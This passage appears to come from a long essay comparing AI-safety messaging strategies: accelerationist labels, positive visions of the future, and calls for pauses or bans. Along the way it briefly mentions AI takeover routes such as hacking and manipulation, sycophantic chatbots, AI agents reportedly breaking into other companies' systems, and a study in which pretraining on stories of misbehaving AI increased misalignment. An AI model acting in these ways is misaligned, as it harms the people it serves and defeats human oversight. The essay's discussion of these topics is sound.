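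He calls both measures temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The extra time is for building defences against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. A government would be unlikely to let foreign bodies switch off its AI hardware unless its rivals accepted the same rule, so installing the chips would require much the same international agreement as a treaty to halt development.

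Buterin was still arguing with safety advocates at the end of 2026. In an essay responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, he criticised "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought the plan could make the laboratories distrust one another and leave decisions about advanced AI to a few people, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He preferred stronger defences in many places, wider access to models that anyone can download and, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), international oversight. He seems less opposed to a halt than to letting one company decide when it happens.

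### What the label led to

The most concrete result was a programme called "def/acc" at Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies. It offered founders a twelve-week stipend and a possible investment of $250,000, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that promoted the programme when it interviewed Buterin on its podcast. Founders who joined had to work on a protective technology, a kind of action that e/acc never asked of its members.

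In November 2024, d/acc had its own day at Devcon, the Ethereum conference. The programme ranged from biological defence and secure cryptography to longevity research, and ended with *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Buterin was pleased that specialists from such different fields took a real interest in one another's work. There is also a d/acc research group, which examines the philosophy critically, and a d/acc podcast, In The Clouds.

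Some of the work done in the slogan's spirit began before the slogan existed. Buterin's 2025 review of progress includes Community Notes and open-source vaccines, both of which predate the name. So does Balvi, a fund that pays for research on airborne disease and requires the results to be open source. Its money came from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. The label may have helped such projects find allies.

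Nearly all of this activity took place among technologists, and much of it among people who already followed Ethereum. Buterin has since tried a phrase without the suffix, "sanctuary technology", which Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*. It means systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Someone who has never heard of e/acc could at least guess what the phrase might mean.

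### Buterin against Verdon

On March 25, 2026, Buterin debated Verdon, alias Beff Jezos, on a podcast produced by Andreessen's investment firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lasts 98 minutes, and its topics include whether anyone can steer acceleration, who would hold power, whether slowing AI is realistic or desirable, and how people could remain relevant. The two movements had already taken public positions on each of these topics.

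Verdon argues for letting markets steer technology, and Buterin responds with past problems that people fixed through deliberate effort. His solar example shows governments speeding up a technology, but he also needs to show that they can hold one back. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for that, though the chemicals it restricted were far less valuable than AI.

Both sides fear concentrated power, but Buterin doubts that spreading capable models widely, as bayeslord proposed, would create a lasting balance. He draws on his experience running Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and the community had to make a deliberate effort to bring its share below 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

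Verdon's case against slowing down rests on his claim that companies correct errors faster than planners do. That is often true when a product fails in small ways and the company can withdraw it, but it doesn't answer the objection about second tries.

Verdon and Buterin's views of the distant future are closer than their labels suggest. Verdon expects minds to move into machines, and Buterin is open to uploading human minds. Buterin's condition, which the *Notes* do not include, is that people keep real control over their lives, because he thinks a world run by friendly superintelligences would turn humans into pets.

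The debate's structure suited an audience of technologists, with about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation and about eight on whether to slow AI down. One of the hosts, Eddy Lazzarin, also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", which appears on the same page as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), its re-release of the debate. Buterin got a long hearing on an unfriendly platform, but his standing in cryptocurrency would probably have got him one whatever he called his position.

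### hum/acc and love/acc

Neither hum/acc nor love/acc has a traceable founding text or an organised following, but their names suggest different standards for judging technology. Under hum/acc, people would speed up whatever serves human beings and leaves them in charge. Under love/acc, they would presumably favour technology that helps people care for one another, and would count it as a failure if machines made people richer but lonelier.

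The closest documented relative of love/acc is cute accelerationism, or cute/acc, which comes from the older philosophical tradition. The theorists Amy Ireland and Maya B. Kronic wrote a book about it and discussed it in Spike Art Magazine's *Is Accelerationism the Same Thing As Falling in Love?*. Kronic describes accelerationism as a series of accelerationisms with no single theory behind them. Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms* (2024) places cute/acc in a history that goes back to 2008 and to attempts to think about capitalism apart from human purposes. If a campaigner used "love/acc" to mean kindness, readers of this literature might expect something much stranger.

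The new labels hum/acc and love/acc both leave the hard choices open. If a company sells a chatbot that lonely people come to love, a supporter of love/acc could praise it for relieving loneliness or condemn it for replacing friends. A supporter of hum/acc faces a hard choice when an AI doctor makes fewer mistakes than a human one, because serving patients then conflicts with keeping people in charge.

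Three questions help compare these names with d/acc: does the name imply a policy, could opponents use it without changing what they do, and does it mean anything to people outside technology circles? The answers below are judgements about the words, because no public survey has tested any of the three names.

| Label | Implies a policy? | Usable by opponents unchanged? | Clear to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
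| d/acc | Partly: build defences first | Yes, and some already use it | No, until someone explains the "d" |
| hum/acc | No | Yes | "Human" is clear, the suffix isn't |
| love/acc | No | Yes | "Love" is clear, but its link to AI isn't |

The name d/acc does best on policy, because developers can at least infer from "defensive" what to build. But nothing in the name refers to the pause button, and a supporter could work on vaccines for years without hearing of it. The name also hasn't kept out people with other aims. Some who call themselves d/acc have kept "decentralised" from Buterin's list but dropped "defensive", and he complains that they openly describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

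Hum/acc would be even easier to take over. Andreessen already presents AI as pro-human, so he could adopt the label and go on opposing regulation. A seller of companion chatbots could do the same with love/acc. To prevent this, a campaign would have to attach a demand to the name, such as a limit on training more powerful models, and repeat the demand until people connected it with the name.

The main obstacle for outsiders is the "/acc" suffix that all three names share. It signals membership to people who remember e/acc, and may still help recruit engineers. But teachers, actors and church leaders have endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which does not use the suffix. Adding it for an audience like that would mean explaining an internet joke from 2022, and perhaps also the neo-Nazi associations of the word "accelerationism".

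## Arguments for leading with a positive vision

The names hum/acc and love/acc suggest a better future without describing one. Several writers who take the dangers of AI seriously have described the futures they want at length. They give four reasons for doing this: planners need a goal, hope keeps people working, critics of AI otherwise sound opposed to all progress, and predicting a bad outcome can help bring it about. They wrote mostly for technologists and other people in AI safety, so their reasons may not apply to a message for the public.

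### The futures on offer

*Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, stays closest to daily life. In the future it describes, AI files people's taxes and robots wash their dishes. A job-hunter's AI searches every vacancy and negotiates with the employer's AI. Two countries on the brink of war simulate it, see who would win and agree terms without fighting. Everyone has a personal tutor. Later, medicine ends involuntary death, and people on a basic income spend their time on art, sport and one another, as wealthy Victorians did and as people do for a week at the Burning Man festival. The essay also covers what could go wrong, including people giving up their friends for AI companions.

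Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, hopes for "a loving plurality of posthumanities", in which human beings live alongside many new kinds of mind. In this future, hunger and the decay of old age are gone, and engineers can program matter almost as they now program computers. He calls the way there "coceleration", which means developing AI's abilities only while the supply of safety keeps up. He also considers an alternative, a "precautionary world" that radically slows superintelligence, synthetic biology and other destabilising technologies, but admits that he hasn't imagined it in nearly as much detail.

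*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a more modest proposal. It calls for AI products that help people flourish as well as keeping them from harm. The ideal assistant would help someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone, and would sometimes resist a user's passing impulse if it conflicted with their stated long-term goals. Users and communities would choose those goals for themselves.

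*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey from 2026, sorts the more distant visions into five overlapping clusters:

- AI makes the world so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperating pays better than fighting.
- Communities live by their own values, and anyone can leave.
- Humanity puts off its permanent choices until it understands them better.
- Humanity strikes a deal with its AI successors and keeps a limited share of the universe.
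- AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then helps to bring it about.

People who study the subject consider all five positive, but a campaigner would probably not put the deal with our AI successors on a leaflet.

In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Steven Byrnes describes four groups of people with different hopes for AI. The first wants helpers that do what humans ask, the second wants autonomous AIs that do whatever they think best, the third wants human brains with greatly enhanced abilities, and the fourth would not build transformative AI at all. Byrnes calls the fourth group an uneasy coalition, because some of its members only want to wait until the technology is safe, while others would like to stay in the ordinary human world and improve it. A halt is therefore some people's positive vision, and a movement that picks a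 different one will disappoint them.

### A goal to steer by

The argument from direction has two premises:

1. A movement plans better when it can reason backwards from an outcome it wants. (Empirical.)
2. "No catastrophe" covers too many outcomes, some of them far better than others, to serve as that outcome. (Partly a value judgement, since people must decide which outcomes are better.)

So the movement should describe a future it wants.

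*Mapping Positive Visions* describes this as a problem of navigation, because an enormous range of futures contain no catastrophe, and humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still fall far short of what was possible.

Laukkonen and colleagues make the same argument about AI systems. They picture a system's possible behaviours as a landscape. Safety rules push the system away from a few bad regions but leave a wide middle region that is merely "not-unsafe". A chatbot that flatters its users can fall in this region, and developers have to remove such faults one at a time, sometimes after they have done damage. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying illness. It became good at diagnosis, but its measures couldn't show what a good life was. When psychologists began to study well-being directly, they found that their methods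 could also relieve some psychiatric symptoms. In the same way, an AI trained to support flourishing might avoid harms that nobody had thought to prohibit.

That argument is reasonable for training, where a developer has to decide how a system behaves in every conversation. But a campaign against one dangerous act only has to prevent that act. For example, the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer did not need to agree on how people should live once it was healthy.

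A more serious objection is that people agree more readily about disaster than about flourishing. *Mapping Positive Visions* concedes this, and Laukkonen and colleagues accept that preventing harm has clearer criteria for success. They also worry about paternalism, since a company could build its own idea of the good life into a product and nudge users towards it without telling them. They reply that users should choose their own goals. A campaign for a law can't offer that choice so easily, because the law would apply to everyone.

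William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, advises against aiming at any specific utopia. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he says that philosophers' utopias often look dystopian soon afterwards, and that a society which locked in today's best guess would also lock in its mistakes. But he doesn't think fixing obvious problems one by one is enough, because it could miss a threat to humanity's existence. He proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer itself towards something really good. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for making decisions and left the results open.

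MacAskill's answer preserves much of the argument, because people with very different ideals might all accept a world where power is widely spread and mistakes can still be corrected. This vision is vague, however. Audiences can picture a cure for cancer or a four-day week, but they may struggle to picture a good process for collective reflection, and nobody has tested whether it would move them.

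Even a vivid vision of the future may not help with planning. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most visions skip the dangerous period in which AI is automating research, institutions aren't ready and it isn't settled who will hold power. What people do in that period will largely decide which future they get. A legislator who reasons backwards from a world without disease will get little idea of what to put in next year's bill. The survey's best answer is that tools for forecasting, negotiating and reasoning together would be useful in nearly every vision. Like d/acc, this helps engineers and funders decide what to build but doesn't give voters anything to demand.

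### Keeping people in the movement

The argument from motivation rests on three premises, all of them empirical:

1. Constant talk of catastrophe exhausts or paralyses many people who would otherwise help.
2. A future to look forward to keeps more of them working.
3. The movement gains more by keeping these people than it loses by warning the public less.

From these it follows that the movement should lead with hope.

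*Mapping Positive Visions* makes mild versions of the first two arguments but offers no data for them. It says that catastrophe can be paralysing "for some" and that a clear vision can help people stay engaged.

Nielsen's own experience is an example. He worked largely on artificial intelligence from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt whether anyone should. He thought about changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline. He was deeply pessimistic for some time. Then the researcher Catherine Olsson prompted him to ask whether someone could accept the danger and still be an optimist. He ended up with a list of research projects on kinds of safety that markets don't supply, and he advised others not to work for AGI companies unless those companies make major sacrifices for that kind of safety.

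He also retells a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman. After working on the atomic bomb, Feynman sat in a New York restaurant and calculated how much of the city such a bomb would destroy. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy to bother. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead.

The men in both stories already knew and cared about the danger, and needed a reason to carry on. When Nielsen discusses whole societies, he gives fear much of the credit. He concludes from nuclear weapons, air pollution and the ozone layer that humanity has responded better the worse it expected the threat to be. If he is right about both hope and fear, warnings recruit people and help win treaties, and hope keeps the recruits from burning out. A movement might then do best to talk about good futures with its own members and about danger with the public, which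 is close to the opposite of leading with a positive vision.

An organisation could test this fairly easily by giving a random half of its new volunteers an extra session on the future they are working for, then counting how many in each half are still active a year later. The third premise is harder to test because it compares people who stayed with people who never joined.

### The single dial

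In June 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published an essay called "The Dial of Progress". In it he tried to explain why Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he admired, had replied to warnings about AI with arguments he thought were bizarrely poor. His theory was that they believed public debate could register only whether a speaker was for or against progress, like a single dial. Turning the dial up leads a society to build houses, power stations and AI, and turning it down makes everything need permission. On this view, even a narrow, accurate warning about AI turns the whole dial down, so a supporter of progress should oppose it. Mowshowitz discussed the essay on the economics podcast EconTalk (2023) on June 27.

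The argument for positive visions that people draw from the dial runs like this:

1. Many people place every speaker on a single line from less progress to more. (Empirical.)
2. They therefore hear a demand to stop one technology as hostility to technology in general. (Empirical.)
3. A speaker who praises progress first can avoid this. (Empirical.)
4. Progress in general is good, so safety advocates can praise it honestly. (Mostly a value judgement.)

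So safety advocates should put what they are for before what they are against.

Mowshowitz's main example is the pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups choose controlled infection, combined with isolation. Cowen answered that in practice this would mean letting the virus run wild, because governments could send only very blunt messages. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen was partly right, but points out that people became more discriminating over time about masks, contaminated surfaces and meeting outdoors. He credits those who kept supporting the sensible version of a precaution while opposing the silly one.

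He would turn the dial as high as it goes, despite AI. He thinks people in a prosperous society, with something to hope for and protect, would make better decisions about AI too. He offers the accelerationists a trade in which safety advocates would campaign loudly for housing, energy and medical progress, and the accelerationists would work for them too and stop using bad arguments to dismiss the danger from AI.

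Nielsen has often heard people conclude that anyone who worries about existential risk must be a pessimist. He calls this false, and compares people who protect their optimism by denying the risk to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and ignores the diagnosis.

There is evidence that the dial is less general than this. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that most people want rules for superweapons and don't think of superweapons as progress. If that is how the public thinks, a campaigner doesn't need to praise technology first, only to persuade people that superintelligence is more like a weapon than an ordinary technology. A warning might do that better than a vision. People who care a great deal about progress can also distinguish between technologies. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford describe both effective altruists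 and advocates of progress as very interested in how to steer technology.

According to the discussion under Mowshowitz's essay, Cowen suggested a different remedy. He asked why campaigners hadn't persuaded car dealers in Republican states to sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, given their political influence. Mowshowitz didn't find the suggestion helpful, but it has some logic, because people don't suspect car dealers of disliking business or technology. If the problem is that listeners think the speaker opposes progress, a different messenger might solve it without a positive vision.

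The dial argument also supports something narrower than a positive vision of AI. A speaker could show goodwill towards progress by supporting new housing and nuclear power, then call for a halt to superintelligence without promising anything about AI. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same call for a halt and telling a random half that the speaker supports new housing and nuclear power. If the dial exists, that half should be less likely to think the speaker is against technology, though they might not be more likely to support the halt.

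### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

The remaining argument has three premises, again all empirical:

1. Warnings about powerful AI attract people who go on to build it.
2. AI models that learn from predictions of bad AI behaviour become more likely to behave badly.
3. Descriptions of good outcomes weaken these effects.

So people should write more about how AI could go well.

Rudolf and Florence illustrate it with the myth of Oedipus. Oedipus's father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him, so he ordered the child's death. Oedipus survived and grew up with another family. Years later he met his father on a road and killed him without knowing who he was. If his father had ignored the prophecy, Oedipus might have recognised and spared him.

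Rudolf and Florence's modern example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky got him interested in AGI. This is weak evidence that the warnings drew him in. By Rudolf and Florence's own account, the AI safety movement began on a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others hoped to bring about an explosion of machine intelligence and colonise the universe. An ambitious reader could have come away thinking mainly about what AGI might achieve. DeepMind and OpenAI both started out with enormous promises. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis planned to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", which is clearly a positive vision.

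Predictions can also defeat themselves. Nielsen notes that a strong enough argument for a danger will probably change what people do and so help to avert it, as happened with the ozone layer. A warning that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may tempt founders to build it and alarm legislators, so whether the warning increases or reduces the danger presumably depends on how many of each hear it and what they can do about it.

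The premise about AI models has much better support. A language model first learns by predicting text in a huge collection of documents, including many about AI. This stage is called pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of whether the writing about AI affects how models behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on collections with different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The kind of later training that companies use to turn a raw model into a product weakened these effects but did not remove them.

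This is a large effect in a well-designed experiment, though the models were small by the standards of 2026. Tice and colleagues varied how documents described the behaviour of AI systems; they did not compare visions of society with demands for a halt. "Stop the race" is mostly about what companies do, and a picture of a shorter working week might not mention AI behaviour at all. A detailed story about an AI that tricks its makers, however, would be the kind of text to worry about.

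Changing the training data is also a simpler remedy than asking critics to watch their words. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining, and a company can add as many documents about well-behaved AI as it likes. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to do something similar with writing that shows people and communities thriving. A few engineers can change a training collection far more easily than a movement can change what millions of people write. If a company declined to do this, it would deserve criticism, but other people would hardly have a reason to stop describing a danger they believed in.

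### Whether praise speeds up the race

A positive vision could do harm by making AGI sound too attractive. Nielsen, who favours imagining good futures, explains how. He uses "hyper-entity" to mean an imagined object that people expect someone to build. In San Francisco he met hundreds of people who had arranged their lives around AGI. They talked about it constantly and founded companies to pursue it, though it did not exist. He concludes that shared belief is AGI's most valuable accelerant. He also thinks AGI would arrive considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War was in its later stages.

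A safety campaign that promises AGI will end disease adds to that belief. It may also reassure the people it is trying to mobilise. In one randomised experiment, positive messages about AI lowered support for regulating it.

One reply is that the public already hears these promises often. *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that the heads of the leading AI companies routinely talk of curing diseases, solving energy and letting people work less. Another leaflet would add little to the excitement, and it could raise questions the company heads usually leave out, such as who would hold power afterwards. This is fair, but it shows only that the leaflet would do little harm, not that it would do any good, and audiences may remember the promised cures but forget the questions about power.

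A better reply is to promise the good things without promising AGI, since people can work on most of them directly. Just as an environmentalist can campaign for solar panels without claiming that the future depends on oil, a safety advocate can campaign for vaccines, clean energy and better schools, with narrower AI tools where they help. Nielsen thinks progress on other imagined inventions would speed up dramatically if they attracted as much talent, money and conviction as AGI has. One of his examples is a device that would detect germs around a person and adjust their immune system to fight them off.

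Rudolf and Florence would probably object that this gives up too much. They expect most of AI's long-run value to come from faster research. They also worry that the world's population will be shrinking by the end of the century, which would mean fewer new ideas unless machines make up the difference. Meanwhile, by their figure, more than 50 million people a year die against their will.

If AGI prevented all 50 million of those deaths each year from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lose about 0.6% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If AGI prevented fewer deaths, a smaller cut would be enough. How much a delay would reduce the risk is an empirical question, though a very hard one. Whether to count future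 generations, or to give extra weight to people who are already ill, is a value judgement.

A campaign could therefore describe a good future in some detail and still ask for a halt to superintelligence. The people in Byrnes's survey who never want transformative AI could support that message as it stands. Someone like Nielsen would find it harder to support, because that future would have to leave out the new kinds of mind he most hopes to see.

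## Arguments for openly asking for a halt

Since March 2023, campaigners have published demands that AI companies stop, ranging from a six-month break in training the largest models to a worldwide ban with no end date. An argument for one demand may therefore not support another.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first widely signed demand was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but the laboratories carried on training. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published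 nine days after the letter, stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead companies building the technology. They gave up little by signing, because the statement calls for no specific action.

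PauseAI, an activist group also founded in 2023, kept the word "pause" from the letter but dropped the six-month limit. Holly Elmore, who founded its US branch, wants "a global, indefinite moratorium" on developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, "until it is safe to proceed".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "Shut It Down". They want a worldwide treaty under which inspectors would monitor any sizeable collection of AI chips, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips.

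The same year, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for lifting it and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. More than 134,000 people have signed, and the institute's own polling found 64% agreement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

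On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. "Defendants must be stopped," they wrote in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day they filed, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems run research into stronger ones.

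A pause can be stricter than a ban, depending on what each covers. The superintelligence statement concerns something that does not exist yet, so a company could release several stronger chatbots without clearly breaching it. The lawsuit would stop the next model, but it would bind only five groups of companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal would bind everyone with more than a few chips.

Several of these campaigners also offer a positive vision. The 2023 letter ends by inviting people to enjoy a "long AI summer", in which society benefits from the systems it already has. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the 2025 statement, pairs the call for a ban with the prospect of a "pro-human AI renaissance". Because the best-known stop-focused messages combine warnings with promises, their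 reception can't show how people would respond to a warning alone.

### Saying what you believe

The simplest argument for asking for a halt is that some people think one is necessary. If a campaigner expects superintelligence to kill everyone but publicly asks only for better safety reports, listeners will reasonably conclude that the danger is modest. Elmore says she would feel wrong keeping such a warning from the public. She also thinks the quieter strategy confuses people. Most people would not expect someone who fears a technology to take a job building it, so when safety advocates work at AI companies, the public may decide that they are insincere or want rules that favour their employers.

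The plaintiffs in San Francisco centred their case on the mismatch between AI executives' warnings and their decision to keep building. As evidence, they quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

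A campaigner who, like Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% can honestly demand a halt, since most people would want a bridge closed if it had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing. But telling people that they are all going to die would overstate that estimate. Only someone about as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly repeat the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

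Being honest about the danger also doesn't settle what to say first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts the danger but recommends opening with something else when addressing the public. The essay credits the three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, with using the extinction message to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. This impressive result is evidence for being frank with politicians about the danger, but not for demanding a halt, because "safety measures" can mean much less than that.

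### A demand a legislator can use

Legislators can vote for a moratorium, but they can't do much with a feeling of unease or hope. Elmore compares "Pause AI" with "Align AI", which refers to a technical problem that most people misunderstand, and "Regulate AI", which could mean almost anything, including rules that AI companies would like. She thinks a pause is hard to misread in a harmful way. Even a clumsy version passed by a legislature would probably make AI development less dangerous.

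She also wants to shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a new model is dangerous, to its maker, who under a pause would have to show that it was safe. Medicines are already regulated this way, and Tegmark describes the US Food and Drug Administration's rules as a ban on selling any drug that hasn't passed its trials.

The demands are less precise than they sound. Models have uneven abilities, so a judge applying a ban on anything "more capable" would have to decide whether it covered a new model that was better at biology but worse at writing software. The superintelligence statement leaves open how many scientists make a "broad" consensus and which scientists count. If 90% must agree, a small group of determined doubters could make the ban permanent.

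Tegmark replies that legislators first outlawed child pornography in principle, and experts then worked out who counted as a child and what counted as pornography. Elmore similarly thinks campaigners should supply the spirit of a law and leave the wording to legislators. Many laws do come about roughly this way, but it means a campaign is clear mainly about the direction it wants policy to move. People can tell that a pause means less training, even if nobody has settled how to measure it.

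In September 2026, company leaders chose the word "pace". According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman explained that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, saying only that it should be slower than it otherwise could be. Outsiders would struggle to catch OpenAI breaking that promise, because nobody can observe how fast it would have gone otherwise.

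### Making moderate demands look reasonable

Before working on AI, Elmore campaigned for animals and saw groups take very different approaches to the same companies. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, was pleased when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean-meat start-up, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. More radical activists broke into farms at night and filmed the animals. This pressure gave companies a reason to deal with the polite groups. Elmore thinks a strong demand for a pause would help AI reformers with more moderate demands in the same way.

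The events of September 2026 fit this theory. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI when the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. But the executives might have done the same without Sanders's campaign. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning four days before the endorsements, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems in July.

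Experiments on other movements partly support the theory. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg told participants about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and varied the description of a second group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed milder by comparison, although its description had not changed. Support for the moderate group did not increase when the second group had a radical agenda but used ordinary tactics.

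That last finding counts against the bargaining argument, because a demand to halt AI is an agenda. If the same holds for AI, publishing a strong demand won't by itself make anyone else look reasonable. Radical tactics are a poor remedy, since Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. PauseAI also has to respond to the actions of people it doesn't control. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the suspect in one attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, and the group "unequivocally" condemned the attack and all violence.

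None of these experiments concerns AI. A researcher could adapt them by describing to all participants a group that wants safety tests for new models, and telling a random half about a second group that wants all frontier training to stop. Everyone would then rate only the first group. Even if hearing about the second group raised those ratings, the experiment would measure ordinary people's opinions, whereas Elmore's story about Tyson concerns what companies do under pressure.

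### Tegmark's two camps

An AI company can put "keep the future human" on its website without changing anything else, but it can't easily endorse a ban on what it is trying to build. Tegmark uses this difference to divide the AI safety community into two camps. People in the first want to race to superintelligence safely. They think someone will build it anyway, because of competition, China or weak regulation, and would rather their own company or country got there first. People in the second camp oppose the race because they expect superintelligence to escape control, concentrate power or kill everyone.

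Both camps signed the 2023 extinction statement, so it did not reveal the split. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 statement and none did. He thinks the first camp tends to accept voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards, which would still permit powerful tools for science and medicine. He complains that people constantly ask him whether he is a "boomer or a doomer", as though he had to be for AI or against it. Limiting the demand to superintelligence lets him answer that he supports most AI.

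Many people don't fit this division. One effective altruist ran a poll on the movement's online forum and got 39 votes. About 13% of voters wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some kind of pause now and 21% wanted one if AI crossed a particular threshold. The largest single group, 31%, preferred other regulation to a race or a pause, and only 5% wanted to speed AI up in a safe American laboratory. The sample is tiny and probably unrepresentative, and one reader replied that what counts is where the movement's money and influence go. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, don't fit the division either, because they think people can't prevent superintelligence but want to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

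Companies can also turn a slowdown to their advantage. The investor David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeal was otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be deciding how fast everyone could move. The lawsuit raises a similar problem because it would hold each company to its own best system, so a company that was behind on November 12 would have to stay behind.

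AI companies can't easily co-opt a demand that none of them will accept, but that also means someone else has to enforce it. If the movement can't persuade a government to do that, its refusal to compromise will have achieved nothing.

### Whether a halt is possible

Many people who would like a halt think it can't happen. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that coordinating a slowdown between companies and countries was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" today. Amodei's plan ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, shared tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full slowdown or pause.

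The companies' incentives explain part of the difficulty. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this reasoning, known as the prisoner's dilemma, to AI companies. Brief halts do happen. Altman said that the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But a longer halt would need rivals to stop too.

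The companies could get into legal trouble by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that after the September declarations, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they had illegally restrained competition by agreeing to slow down. Some of these companies are also being sued for refusing to stop. The dilemma and the antitrust problem are both reasons to address the demand to governments, because a law would bind every company at once without requiring a deal between competitors.

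Elmore thinks governments could enforce a halt. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and when she made her case Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips they needed. She concedes that researchers might keep finding better training methods during a pause on hardware, and that abilities could jump unpredictably once someone applied those methods to larger computers. Gradually raising the permitted amount of computing power on a fixed schedule could reduce this risk, but it would also weaken the halt.

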